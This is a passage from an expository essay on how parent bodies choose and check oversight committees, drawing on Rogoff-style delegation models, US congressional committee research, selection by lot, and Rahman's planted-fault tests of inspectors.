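But a target does not always remove the need for a strict banker. *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, by Herrendorf and Lockwood, models wage-setters who learn something about a coming shock before they sign. The temptation to inflate then varies from period to period, and a target or contract may not remove all of it. If so, the government should still appoint a banker who cares more about inflation than the government does. A board faces a similar choice between appointing strict members and giving members who share its views a strict written standard. The written standard is likely to work better when the temptation to waive tests is about the same for every release.

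### Bargaining with outsiders and with opponents

A parent may also want an extreme overseer to represent it in negotiations. In *Intercameral Bargaining and Intracameral Organization in Legislatures*, Gailmard and Hammond (2011) argue that a legislative chamber can gain from a committee that does not represent its members, because the committee strengthens the chamber's position against the other chamber.

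Suppose one chamber wants a policy at 0 and the other wants 10. Each side will refuse anything more than 8 units from its ideal, so they can agree on anything from 2 to 8, and they settle in the middle at 5. If the first chamber hands the negotiation to a committee whose ideal is −4, the committee will refuse anything above 4. The two sides can then agree only on something from 2 to 4, and they settle at 3. By appointing a committee that disagrees with it, the first chamber gets a policy two units closer to its own ideal than it would have negotiated itself.

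The committee needs real power to refuse, and the other side has to believe it has that power. If the full chamber can accept an offer without the committee's consent, the other side can wait for it to do so. The committee can also be too extreme. One at −7 would refuse anything above 1, and no agreement would be possible. Agreement also fails if both chambers send unrepresentative members, because a committee at 14 for the second chamber refuses anything below 6, while the committee at −4 refuses anything above 4. Both chambers might then prefer to go back to sending representative members.

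An observer who compares only the committee's views with the chamber's could easily mistake this strategy for capture. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the committee's stance wins concessions that the whole chamber values or mainly benefits the people the committee supervises.

The parent can't always keep an opponent out of the organisation. An investor with very different views, for example, might have the right to nominate candidates for chair of the safety committee, and sometimes his candidate will win. *Embracing the Enemy* (Delgado-Vega and Schneider, 2024) studies a principal in this position, who can support either a "friend" whose aims are close to hers or an "enemy" whose aims are not. Her support raises either agent's chance of taking charge but cannot guarantee it. Both agents want the post for its own sake as well as for the power to set policy.

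If this happened only once, the principal should back her friend. In repeated dealings, she should back the friend until the enemy first takes charge, then offer the enemy continued support as long as he moderates his policy. A friend who shares her aims exactly needs no such offer, because he will choose her preferred policy whenever he leads.

The bargain depends on the enemy believing that the principal's support will continue, even though she will be tempted to return to her friend. If she cannot commit in advance and her friend shares her aims exactly, either the agents value the post enough to sustain the full bargain or cooperation collapses. If she disagrees somewhat with her friend, cooperation weakens more gradually as the post becomes less valuable.

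Delgado-Vega and Schneider compare this with parliamentary parties that at first exclude an extremist newcomer and later work with it. They also cite a 2009 study by Xuan, which found that chief executives favour divisions far from their own background. This fits the theory, but an executive might do the same to appear fair. They also assume that the principal can never permanently exclude either agent. A board that can do so has less reason to bargain with an opponent.

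### Loyalty and competence

The ally principle applies to equally able candidates, but a board often has to choose between a close ally and someone who knows the field better. In the basic model, suppose an ally with no bias learns the right decision half the time and otherwise guesses the midpoint. The board's average loss is about 0.042, half the 0.083 it would lose if the ally always guessed. With an expert who has a bias of 0.2 and always learns the facts, the average loss is 0.029 under the best ceiling. The ally would have to learn the facts about 65% of the time to do as well. A board that can set a sensible limit on discretion can therefore accept a fair amount of bias in return for expertise.

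Dictators who fear being overthrown, especially weak ones, often appoint loyal but mediocre deputies. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) explains that a capable deputy is better at judging which plotters are likely to succeed, and so at knowing when to betray the ruler.

For example, suppose that no plot can succeed without the deputy's help, and that four in ten would succeed with it. Joining a successful plot is worth 1 to the deputy, joining a failed one is worth −3, and staying loyal is worth 0. A mediocre deputy who cannot tell strong plots from weak ones stays loyal, because he would lose 1.4 on average by joining (0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4). A deputy who *can* tell joins the four in ten that will succeed, even though he has no more wish to betray the ruler than the mediocre deputy has.

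*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) explains the same pattern by subordinates' prospects elsewhere. An able official who could find a good post under the next ruler has less reason to protect the present one. Egorov and Sonin later argue that repression makes the problem worse. It reduces the threat to the ruler but raises what he stands to lose if he falls, so he puts more weight on loyalty and makes worse decisions.

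These theories describe dictatorships, and most boards are not at risk of being overthrown by their committees. Gehlbach is working on a successor to Egorov and Sonin's model, and he calls the agent's ability to try to become the principal a "peculiar feature" of his model. Sonin described the original as a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), useful for a rough idea of how things work but not for precise forecasts.

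A milder form of the problem could still affect an oversight body. An able inspector can judge better than a poor one which defects will never come to light, so he knows better when he can safely help the company hide them. But a poor inspector would also miss many defects that nobody asked him to hide. The board would do less harm by having someone else re-examine a random sample of the inspector's cases. Egorov and Sonin's early paper also gives one reason why democracies tend to have abler officials. Dictators would be better off with a milder punishment for failed plotters, but they cannot commit to anything less than death. A parent body whose penalties are fixed by law does not have this problem.

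### Bodies that only inspect and bodies that also decide

Rogoff's argument for a strict overseer hardly applies to a body that only inspects. If the safety committee can report unfinished tests but the board decides whether to release, engineers will try to predict the board's decision. The argument for an extreme negotiator also fails, because an inspector cannot refuse an offer. Both arguments do apply if a charter gives the inspector's findings automatic consequences. For example, a rule that no product may go on sale after an adverse report gives the inspector a veto in practice.

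An inspecting body most needs competence and effort, since the parent depends on it for facts. Turner's result may be useful if someone able to judge the inspectors' work reviews it. For example, if the company's management can challenge a finding before an independent expert who is inclined to side with management, inspectors who lean the other way have more reason to document their findings carefully. If nobody checks the work, the parent should choose able inspectors who share its aims.

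Jo's overshooting effect matters more when the body makes decisions as well as inspecting. A chair who knows the facts as well as her staff can offset their bias when they propose a number of weeks. Offsetting it is much harder when their report leaves something out. An inspecting body therefore has a greater need for a head whom staff will tell about problems, which is a reason not to choose someone whose views are far from theirs.

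A deciding body may have good reason to include members who are stricter, more lenient or more extreme than its parent. But choosing them takes more knowledge than choosing an ally, because the parent has to judge where the staff, the reviewer or the other side stands, as well as the candidate. If it gets this wrong, it may do worse than it would have with an ally. When it knows little about the others, the closest able ally is the safer choice.

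Many safety committees both inspect and decide, and the two tasks can call for different people. A chair appointed for her strictness may deter engineers from leaving tests unfinished, but the engineers may also tell her less about what went wrong. The board could appoint inspectors who are close enough to the engineers to hear about problems, and a stricter committee to rule on what the inspectors find. This adds a layer of delegation, so the board should also receive the inspectors' report directly.

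## Choosing the members of an oversight body

The examples so far assumed that the board knows each candidate's views and can appoint whichever candidate it likes, but large parent bodies seldom fill seats that way. In the US House of Representatives, the chamber's rules cover some of the procedure for assigning members to committees, and the two parties' rules set more specific criteria, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committees*. A committee's views therefore depend on who may ask for a seat and who chooses among those who ask.

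### Ways of filling the seats

Suppose an assembly of 100 members needs a committee of 15 to decide how many weeks a hazardous product must be tested. The members' preferences range evenly from 0 to 10 weeks, so a vote of the whole assembly would settle on 5. The 55 members who want the least testing form the majority party, and its middle member wants 2.75 weeks. The other 45 form the minority party, whose middle member wants 7.75. The committee also votes by majority, so it chooses the number of weeks its own middle member wants.

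| Method | Committee's decision (weeks) | Distance from the assembly |
|---|---|---|
| The whole assembly elects each member separately | 5 | 0 |
| Each party gets its share of seats and sends a cross-section of its members | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| Each party gets its share of seats and its leader picks people from the party's middle | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| The fifteen members keenest on testing volunteer | 9.25 | 4.25 |
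| Lot | 5 on average | 0.9 on average |

Dividing the seats by party share gives the majority party eight and the other party seven. The committee's views are more than ten times as far from the assembly's when the majority party's leader picks its eight members as when they are a cross-section of the party. A fair division of seats determines which party controls the committee, but the leader can still fill all eight of his party's seats with people who share his aims, and they can outvote the other seven.

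Election works perfectly here only because the members vote as individuals. If the 55 members of the majority party agree on a list beforehand, they can elect all fifteen committee members, and the committee will probably end up near 2.75 weeks. Wikisum's *Kiewiet and McCubbins*, a set of student notes on a 1991 book about delegation in Congress, reports that party leaders tend to come from the ideological middle of their own party. That makes them good agents of the party, but the chamber as a whole has a different ideological middle.

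Volunteers often know the subject well, but they also tend to have a stake in it. New members of the House send their party a ranked list of the committees they want. Evans (2011), in *Congressional Committees*, describes Kenneth Shepsle's study of the requests that House Democrats made between 1958 and 1974. Members requested committees that matched their districts and their own past work. Former teachers and union officials, for instance, were drawn to the Education and Labor Committee. Local interests mattered much less on the most prestigious committees, because so many members competed for each seat. A parent body that worries about its volunteers' interests might therefore try to make the seats attractive to members who have no stake in the subject.

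Some parent bodies reserve seats for members of other committees. The new committee then inherits some of those committees' knowledge, along with whatever bias they have. In the example, if four of the fifteen seats go to members who want 9 weeks and the other eleven go to members who want 5, the committee still decides on 5. If eight seats are reserved for people who want 9 weeks, it decides on 9.

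Sitting members may also choose new members, as they do in many charitable trusts and may do in the trusts of AI companies. This protects the overseer from outside pressure but also preserves its mistakes. Suppose all five members of a committee have come to favor a period three weeks longer than their parent body does, and one of them leaves each year. The middle member will share the parent's view after three years if the parent chooses replacements who agree with it, but the gap will persist if the remaining members choose people like themselves.

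When members are promoted by seniority, nobody chooses who is promoted. According to Evans, seniority became the nearly automatic way of selecting House committee chairs after 1946, which made the chairs hard for party leaders to control. The Democrats removed three senior chairs at the end of 1974 for being out of step with the party's liberal agenda. After the 1994 election, the Republicans limited how long chairs could serve. When the first group had to leave in 2000, party loyalty and fundraising skill counted for more than seniority in choosing their successors.

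### Drawing members by lot

A lottery favours no one, but it can easily give the minority in the parent body a majority on the committee. Suppose the 100 members of a parent body are divided 55 to 45 on some question, and we draw fifteen of them at random. The probability of drawing exactly *j* members from the minority is the number of such committees, C(45, *j*) × C(55, 15 − *j*), divided by the number of possible committees, C(100, 15), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*.

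| Members from the minority side | Probability |
|---|---|
| 8 | 17.3% |
| 9 | 10.1% |
| 10 | 4.4% |
| 11 | 1.4% |
| 12 or more | 0.3% |
| Total | 33.5% |

The minority side therefore controls the committee about one time in three. Tripling the committee to 45 members, where control takes 23 seats, nearly halves that risk, to 18.2% by the same calculation.

Real legislatures are often more evenly divided than this. Espino and Franz (2003), in *Re-Testing Committee Composition Hypotheses for the U.S. Congress*, simulated 10,000 random committees for each of three chambers. When they drew 45 members from a House with 253 Democrats and 182 Republicans, the minority party controlled 12% of the committees. In a House divided 226 to 209, it controlled 39%. When they drew committees of 21 from a chamber divided 51 to 49, it controlled about 46%.

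These mistakes do less harm than their frequency suggests, because a random committee errs most often when the parent is almost evenly divided. In the 55–45 case, the right decision disappoints 45 members and the wrong one disappoints 55. A committee of fifteen disappoints 48.4 on average, 7% more than a vote of the whole parent would, and a committee of 45 disappoints 46.8, or 4% more.

*Representative Committees of Peers* (Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2020) also measures a decision by the number of people who disagree with it. It proves that a random committee of *k* members produces an expected number of disagreements at most 1 + 3.639/√*k* times the lowest possible number. This holds for a parent of any size, any number of yes-or-no questions and any pattern of opinion. The limit is 1.94 times the lowest possible number with fifteen members, and 1.54 times with 45.

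The bound is loose for committees of this size. Meir and colleagues calculate an exact worst case of 1.316 for a committee of three. The same method, applied to a very large parent, gives a worst case of about 1.11 for fifteen members, when opinion is divided roughly 61 to 39, and about 1.06 for 45. The bound does show how quickly the excess over 1 falls as the committee grows, since halving it takes about four times as many members. If each extra member costs a fixed amount, the best committee size grows with the two-thirds power of the parent's size, so a parent eight times as large needs a committee about four times as large.

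Giving more votes to committee members whose views more people share works extremely well for a single question. If every member of the parent lends a vote to a committee member who agrees with them, the committee errs only when all fifteen of its members come from the minority side, which happens about once in 735,000 draws. But Meir and colleagues show that the method can do harm when there are many questions. People lend their votes to whoever is closest to them overall, so one cluster of like-minded committee members may collect nearly all the votes while holding unusual views on many of the questions. In the worst case, the parent's members' total disagreement with the committee's decisions is then at least 9/8 of the lowest possible, however large the committee.

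They also prove that no selection rule in a broad family has a better worst case than a plain lottery with a majority vote. The family includes every rule that picks or weights members by how often they agree with one another and then has the committee vote on each question separately. If every pair of members disagrees equally often, such a rule has no basis for favoring any member. A parent that knows more than how often members agree can do better. For example, it could draw eight members by lot from the majority party and seven from the minority, which guarantees the majority party control, though only by one vote.

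A lottery makes it hard for the overseen party to groom candidates or for a leader to promise seats in return for favours. Ancient Athens chose about 1,000 of its 1,100 magistrates by lot. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024) studies whether randomly drawn panels decide as the population would. Earlier research mostly asked whether the panels resemble the population, and much less often how their decisions compare. In the paper's model, members already know what they want on each question, whereas an oversight body needs people who can find out the facts. The parent body can hold the lottery among qualified members only, but the oversight body will then represent those qualified members, who may have their own bias.

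### Whom legislative committees serve

Most research on how a parent fills its committees concerns the US Congress, and political scientists have three main accounts of it.

Barry Weingast and William Marshall argued in 1988 that legislators get seats on the committees whose subjects they care most about. A member from a farming district wants influence over crop subsidies, and a member from a port wants influence over shipping. They could promise to vote for each other's bills, but either might break the promise later. If each instead holds a secure seat on the committee that matters to him, and the chamber defers to its committees, the bargain lasts. As Evans explains, this account predicts committees full of "preference outliers", members whose views on the committee's subject are far from the chamber's. An oversight body chosen this way would tend to favour the people it supervises if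 they live in its members' districts.

Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel argued that committees exist to give the whole chamber expertise that most of its members lack. A chamber with this aim should want committees that resemble it, and should accept an unrepresentative one only when its expertise is unusually valuable. This account is the closest to loyalty as defined earlier.

Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue that the majority party controls the committees. Its members share a reputation with voters, so they let their leaders use committee seats to protect it. Cox and McCubbins expect the party to take the most care with committees whose work affects all its members, and to leave committees with narrower effects to the members who want them. They found that the parties refused more than 40% of new members' requests for seats, which is hard to explain if members choose their own committees.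 They also found that members who voted with their party more often were more likely to get a transfer. Shepsle had found no significant effect of loyalty on transfers, but he had less data.

None of these accounts explains everything. Evans cites a study of 26 changes to House committees' jurisdictions from 1919 to 1993, only two of which passed on a party-line vote. He is also persuaded by Forrest Maltzman's argument that committees answer to their outside constituents, their parties and the chamber at once. Which of the three matters most depends on how strong the majority party is and how prominent the committee's subject is.

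### Do US committees differ from their chamber?

The three accounts predict different views among committee members, so researchers tried to measure those views. Weingast and Marshall reported that many committees were strong outliers. Groseclose (1994) re-examined their evidence in *The Committee Outlier Debate* and attributed the result mainly to errors in how they ran their tests.

Krehbiel (1990), in *Are Congressional Committees Composed of Preference Outliers?*, compared committees with their chambers using the ratings that interest groups gave to members of four Congresses, from 1979 to 1986. With only a few exceptions, he could not confidently reject the hypothesis that a committee and its chamber had the same preferences. In a later book he again found one clear outlier, the House Armed Services Committee, which favoured defence spending significantly more than the House did. Some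 other committees, such as Education and Labor, differed from the chamber, but the differences were not statistically significant. The lack of significance is weak evidence of similarity, because a test can detect a difference between a small committee and its chamber only if the difference is large.

Hall and Grofman (1990), in *The Committee Assignment Process and the Conditional Nature of Committee Bias*, objected to measuring committee bias with interest groups' ratings, because those ratings are based on votes in the full chamber. If legislators trade support, as Weingast and Marshall believed, a member from a city will vote for the farm committee's bill, and his record will look like that of a member from a farming area. The votes then hide the bias that researchers are looking for. Hall and Grofman looked instead at how much farming mattered in each senator's state, and found that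 the Senate's agriculture panels were more favourable to farmers than the Senate as a whole. They concluded that bias is "not so much rare as it is conditional".

In another study from 1994, Groseclose compared ten House committees from the 1985–86 Congress with randomly drawn ones. For each committee, he used a computer to draw 20,000 random committees of the same size and record the rating of each one's middle member. He then counted how many were at least as far from the House as the real committee. Almost none were as far out as Armed Services on a defence rating, and only 2% were as far out as Appropriations on a business rating, but 28.5% were as far out as Agriculture on a farmers' union rating. Of the 21 combinations of committee and rating that Espino and Franz list from his study, only these Armed Services and Appropriations results fall below the usual 5% threshold.

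Groseclose also tested whether committees resembled the House more closely than they would if their members were chosen by lottery. None of the 21 committees did at the 5% significance level. His results therefore support neither Weingast and Marshall nor Krehbiel.

Espino and Franz thought Groseclose's lottery was too random, because some of the simulated committees had a majority from the minority party, which never happens in practice. They repeated the test with each committee's actual party shares. Four of the 21 combinations then fell below 5%, as the Committees on Education and Labor and on Foreign Affairs joined the original two. In the more evenly divided House of 1997–98, they tested eight combinations and found one outlier, the Resources Committee on an environmental rating. They judged that none of this changed Groseclose's conclusion.

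A committee that passes his test is no further from its chamber than a committee chosen by lottery would probably be. This is not very reassuring for a parent body, since a lottery can give a minority control of a committee a third of the time.

Dozens of articles joined the dispute, including *Comparing Committee and Floor Preferences* (Snyder and Londregan, 1995). Evans finds that studies using broad measures of left and right tend to find few outliers, while those using measures specific to the committee's subject find more, especially on committees that direct benefits to a limited number of districts. This makes sense, because an ordinary conservative from a wheat-growing district may have unusual views about wheat. A board choosing a safety committee should likewise ask what candidates think about safety tests, since their general outlook on business may reveal little about that. *Outlying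 committees in the statehouse* points out that most of this evidence comes from the US House, so the pattern may differ for committees of other parent bodies.

### Whether the parent may amend

A parent chamber that cannot control who sits on a committee can still control what happens to the committee's proposals. Under an open rule, the chamber may amend a committee's bill as it likes, while under a closed rule it can only accept the bill or keep the existing law.

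The closed rule lets the committee benefit from its expertise. Suppose the facts call for 10 weeks of testing, the committee wants 13, and the existing rule requires 5. The committee can propose 13, and the board will accept because 13 is closer to 10 than 5 is. If the existing rule instead requires 8 weeks and the board learns that 10 would be right, it will accept no more than 12. The committee gets some of the extra testing it wants in exchange for its expertise, and it gets more when the existing rule is worse for the board.

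In 1989 Gilligan and Krehbiel analysed a committee with two informed members who have equal biases in opposite directions. Both members give advice under the open rule, while under the closed rule one proposes a bill and the other comments on it. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017) calculates the parent's expected loss, which we can compare with the loss from a single adviser in the earlier model.

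| Bias of each member | One adviser | Two opposed members, open rule | Two opposed members, closed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.043 | 0.019 |

Under the open rule, the parent follows the members' advice when the two agree and chooses the midpoint when they disagree. The threat of getting the midpoint keeps both members honest when the right decision is far from it. When the right decision is within 2*b* of the midpoint, where *b* is the members' bias, they reveal nothing. This happens in 40% of cases with a bias of 0.1 and 80% with a bias of 0.2, which is why the closed rule does better at the larger bias.

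Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2001 that the same game has another solution. If the parent responds to disagreement in a way that keeps either member from gaining by lying, it can learn everything under the open rule and lose nothing. No one can tell from theory alone which solution people will reach, so Battaglini and his co-authors tested the game in a laboratory.

In their main sessions, 320 students in Hong Kong played 30 rounds for money. In the two-member game, the computer picked a number from 0 to 100 and showed it to two players. A third player, acting as the legislature, heard from both and then chose a number. One of the two informed players wanted a higher result than the legislature did, and the other wanted a lower one. Under the open rule, the legislature's choice rose by an average of 8.5 points for every 10-point rise in the true number when the bias was 10, but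 by only 6 points when the bias was 20. This fits Gilligan and Krehbiel's prediction that more extreme members convey less information, and contradicts Krishna and Morgan's prediction.

Two advisers helped the legislature no more than one did. A player who heard one recommendation tended to follow it, but a player who heard two conflicting ones often ignored both and chose a number near 50. Battaglini and colleagues call this the "confusion effect". They also found no evidence that the closed rule gave the legislature better information. They conclude that the legislature did better when it could amend proposals, although in their abstract they claim this only for when the advisers' bias was smaller.

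A board that appoints two opposed experts, hoping to learn from their arguments, may therefore end up choosing a position midway between them. But the students could send only a number, while real experts can also show the board documents and point out errors in each other's reasoning.

*Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (2012) finds that bills in the House tend to go to committees that share their sponsor's bias, and that the closed rule, which bars amendments, is less likely when the sponsor is more biased. In the table above, the closed rule is worth more when the bias is larger, so the House seems to use the rule less where it is worth more. But a biased sponsor whose bill goes to a like-minded committee is a different case from two members who check each other.

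The best choice of members also depends on where the committee gets its facts. *Legislative Committees as Information Intermediaries* models a committee that must get them from a lobbyist with his own aims, and shows that the legislature can sometimes do best by appointing a biased committee to deal with him. Many overseers likewise depend on the party they oversee for information.

### The Senate's intelligence committee

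When the US Senate created its Select Committee on Intelligence in May 1976, it combined several of these methods. Eight of the fifteen seats were reserved for members of the Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary committees, with two seats for each. The other seven were open to the Senate at large. Party leaders controlled the appointments, and the majority and minority leaders were non-voting members. According to the Congressional Research Service (2004), the founding resolution limited members to eight years on the committee.

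The reserved seats gave each of the four committees two members who knew what the intelligence agencies were doing and could connect it with budgets, military plans, diplomacy or the law. They also gave each committee a way to protect its jurisdiction. Eight seats are a majority of fifteen, but the members holding them would move the intelligence committee's decisions far from what the full Senate would choose only if all four committees leaned the same way. If only the Armed Services members had unusual views, they would have just two of the fifteen votes.

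The eight-year limit on service kept bringing in new senators but made it hard to build up experience. If every member served all eight years and departures were evenly spaced, about two members would leave each year, and the average member would have served for four years. Intelligence officers, by contrast, can spend whole careers in the agencies these senators were supposed to question.

The 9/11 Commission urged Congress to reorganise its committees to oversee intelligence more effectively. By then the Senate's intelligence committee had grown to 17 voting members. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* records that the commission wanted only seven or nine members, with no limit on how long they could serve. Four of them would also sit on other committees, including Armed Services. Those four would hold a majority only if the committee had seven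 members.

The Senate followed part of this advice in October 2004, when it voted 79 to 6 to lift the limit on service. According to the Congressional Research Service's *S.Res. 445*, the resolution reduced the committee only as far as 15 members and let the majority and minority leaders select its chair and vice chair. It also raised the committee to category "A", the Senate's class of major committees. The U.S. Congress' *S.Res.445* summary shows that the Senate kept the limit of seven members at large, which preserved the original balance between open and reserved seats.

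Members who can stay longer have more time to learn how the agencies work, and the commission evidently valued this more than regular turnover. But a senator who hopes to stay for twenty years and eventually become chair also has more reason to please the party leader than one who must leave after eight. The lopsided vote shows that senators of both parties accepted the change, but it isn't evidence that oversight improved. Finding out would require comparing the committee's decisions before and after 2004 with what a fully informed Senate would have decided, and most of the relevant files are secret.

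## How the parent learns what its overseers are doing

A parent that delegates to avoid reading the files will struggle to tell whether its overseer is loyal, even if the overseer has no secrets. Suppose a board's safety committee decides 50 cases a year and each file takes a director 40 hours to read. Reading them all would take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, so a board that did this would gain little from having a committee.

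When accidents are rare, the board learns little about the committee's loyalty by waiting to see how its decisions turn out. If the committee wrongly clears ten products, and each has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in its first year, there is an 82% chance that none does. One accident wouldn't prove disloyalty either, because a loyal committee accepts some risk on the board's behalf.

Secrecy makes it harder for the parent to learn what an overseer is doing. Journalists, competitors and academics check some of the decisions that an overseer makes openly, which spares the parent that work. When the overseer works in secret, it and the party it supervises may be the only ones who know the facts, and the overseer usually writes the summary that the parent reads.

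Scholars disagree about how much control a parent loses by delegating to experts. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes one camp that expects experts to mislead legislators systematically, and so treats delegation as abdication. Another camp points to how much oversight legislatures carry out and assumes it is enough.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for a legislature to watch an agency. In a "police patrol", legislators look for trouble themselves, for example by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, making field observations and holding hearings (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). In a "fire alarm", the legislature sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups watch the agency and complain when it does something wrong.

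McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress has good reason to prefer alarms to patrols. With patrols, Congress spends much of its time on decisions that trouble nobody, while with alarms, the people affected do most of the searching. Congress may therefore still be in control even if it holds few routine inspections, especially if agencies behave well because they expect complaints. Another explanation for the shortage of inspections is that members of Congress have little electoral incentive to carry them out, an argument Morris Fiorina made in the 1980s and Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites.

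Suppose the board patrols by rereading five of the committee's 50 files, chosen at random. It has a 10% chance of rereading any particular bad decision. If the committee made five bad decisions, the board has a 42% chance of rereading at least one.

A complaint works only if somebody sees the harm, that person reports it, and the parent reacts. If the chances of these three steps are 80%, 50% and 50%, the board will act on 20% of bad decisions, twice the 10% it would find by patrol. But if the work is secret and outsiders see only 5% of the harm, the figure for complaints falls to 1.25%. A patrol would still find 10%, provided that the board may open the files and can recognise a bad decision in them.

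### Why complaints fail

Some facts never reach the people who might complain. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, suggests that interest groups may not know how much of a project's cost an agency could have avoided, and so could not report waste. Secrets sometimes leak, but a parent cannot plan on it. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, recalls that in 2019 the news organisation ProPublica exposed a secret Facebook group in which Border Patrol agents joked about migrants' deaths.

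Complaints may also come too late. If a product's damage takes five years to appear, the committee will have decided another 250 cases before anybody complains about the first. If the damage is irreversible, the complaint can at best keep it from happening again.

People also complain more about some mistakes than others. When the safety committee wrongly stops a release, management knows immediately and can complain to the board, but when it wrongly approves one, the people at risk probably don't know the committee exists. A board that relies on complaints will therefore hear mostly that its committee is too strict, and may push it towards leniency.

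People who know about a wrongful approval often work for the company, which may punish them for speaking. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, model an agent who threatens to retaliate against a likely informant if the principal intervenes. If the principal intervenes only after a report, the agent can infer from any intervention that somebody talked, so the threat keeps informants quiet. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that the principal must respond in a way that partly hides what the informant said.

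Suppose only one employee is in a position to report, and she does so in 10 quarters out of 100. If the board investigates only after a report, management can be certain she caused the investigation, even if the board promised to keep her name secret. If the board also investigates 30% of the quarters without a report, it will investigate in 37 quarters out of 100, and only 10 of those investigations will follow a report. If management then suspects her whenever the board investigates, it will be right only 27% of the time.

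The parent must then act on the complaint. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that scholars know much more about the procedures for controlling agencies than about individual legislators' decisions to intervene, even though those procedures sometimes work only if a legislator intervenes. On a board of twelve, each director may assume that another will follow up.

False complaints make this reluctance more reasonable. Lee Jongkon (2019), in an abstract listed under ScienceGate's *congressional oversight*, warns that biased interest groups may make false accusations. One remedy is to make complaining take some effort. In Lupia and McCubbins' model, how much a legislature learns depends partly on how hard it is to raise an alarm. Suppose a written, signed complaint takes time and trouble that the person complaining values at 3. Someone who would gain 2 by annoying the committee stays silent, and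 someone who has lost 10 complains. But if each of a thousand people loses 1 from a bad decision, none of them will complain alone, though together they lose 1,000.

### Planting violations to test the overseer

A parent that cannot rely on complaints needs an overseer who looks carefully and reports honestly. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) proposes a contract that gives the overseer a reason to do both. The draft version (Rahman 2010) introduces it with the example of a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to check every night that the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one without counting, and the same is true of a bonus for a clean result. A fixed wage gives him no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

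In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

We can work out how large the payments must be. Suppose checking a file properly takes an inspector effort worth 1, and the board secretly plants a fault in 5% of the files. The board pays *y* when the inspector reports a planted fault, and *x* when he correctly reports that a file has none. For now, suppose there are no real faults.

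An inspector who always reports "no fault" without looking earns *x* in 95% of cases. If he looks, he also earns *y* for finding the planted fault in the other 5%, but he spends 1 on every file. Looking is worthwhile only if 0.05 × *y* is at least 1, so *y* must be at least 20.

He could also report a fault in every file without looking, and collect *y* 5% of the time. Looking does at least as well as this only if 0.95 × *x* is at least 1, so a correct clean report must earn at least about 1.05. A board that paid only for finding faults would get many false reports. At these minimum payments the inspector does equally well whether he looks or not, so the board should pay slightly more.

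| Share of files with a planted fault | Minimum reward for finding one | Minimum pay for a correct clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1.01 |
| 5% | 20 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 5 | 1.25 |

The reward must be higher if careful inspectors sometimes miss a fault. If they find only four in five planted faults, the minimum reward at a 5% planting rate rises from 20 to 25. The reward need not be money, because Rahman's payments can also represent future benefits such as reappointment. But if reappointment and any other benefits the board can offer are worth only 10 in total, the board must plant faults in at least 10% of the files.

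Many organisations already run tests of this kind. Rahman describes how the US Transportation Security Administration adds images of bombs to airport inspectors' X-ray screens and tries to smuggle weapons past the inspectors. Police departments have dropped wallets containing marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether they handed in the full amount. Customers of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks, include images whose quality they already know among the tasks.

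Rahman's version of the contract pays the inspector nothing for reporting a fault that the board did not plant. This does no harm in his model, because workers who expect inspection commit no violations of their own. In practice, some faults are real, and an inspector who finds one has to guess whether the board planted it. With payments of 20 and 1.05, he should still report it unless real faults outnumber planted ones by more than 19 to one. The board can remove the problem by checking each fault he reports and paying him for real ones too. Confirming a reported fault usually takes much less work than searching a whole file for one.

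The test also fails if somebody tells the inspector where the faults are. Rahman acknowledges that if the principal secretly tells a worker to misbehave and the worker tells the monitor, neither of them has to make any effort. A board should therefore not ask the engineers under inspection to plant the faults, since they work with the inspector every day.

Planting real faults can also be dangerous. With 50 files a year and a 5% planting rate, the board plants five faults every two years. An inspector who misses one in five will approve a product with a planted fault about once every two years, and the board must be ready to stop that product. Rahman mentions that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office smuggled nuclear materials across the border to test the patrols. The benefit of such a test has to justify the risk that something goes wrong.

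A harmless marker avoids this danger. Rahman suggests that the principal could ask the worker to do something trivial, such as change the colour of his socks, and see whether the monitor reports it. A board could put an invented test result into the inspector's copy of a file and keep a sealed list of such inventions. The invented results must look like real ones, or inspectors will learn to search only for them. Even a good test of this kind shows only whether an inspector finds and reports faults, not whether the committee would weigh a known fault as the board would.

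A parent can also compare several overseers. Azrieli (2021), in *Monitoring experts*, studies contracts that tie each expert's pay to everyone's reports, because the decision maker cannot base payments on the truth, even afterwards. The board would not have to plant anything. However, if faults are rare and the board pays two inspectors only for agreeing, both can be paid for reporting "no fault" every time without opening a file.

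### Several parents, one overseer

When several parents share an overseer, each may leave the checking to the others. Gailmard models two legislative committees that supervise the same agency. Each can pay for an audit that may reveal how efficient the agency is, and both learn the result no matter who pays. The committees want the same thing from the agency, so any failure to audit happens only because there are two of them.

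Suppose knowing the facts is worth 6 to each committee, and an audit that always succeeds costs 8. Neither committee will pay 8 for something worth 6 to it, so nobody audits, although an audit would be worth 12 to the two together. If they split the cost, each would pay 4 and gain 2. The problem arises only when the audit costs between 6 and 12. Below 6, one committee would buy it alone, and above 12, it wouldn't be worth buying.

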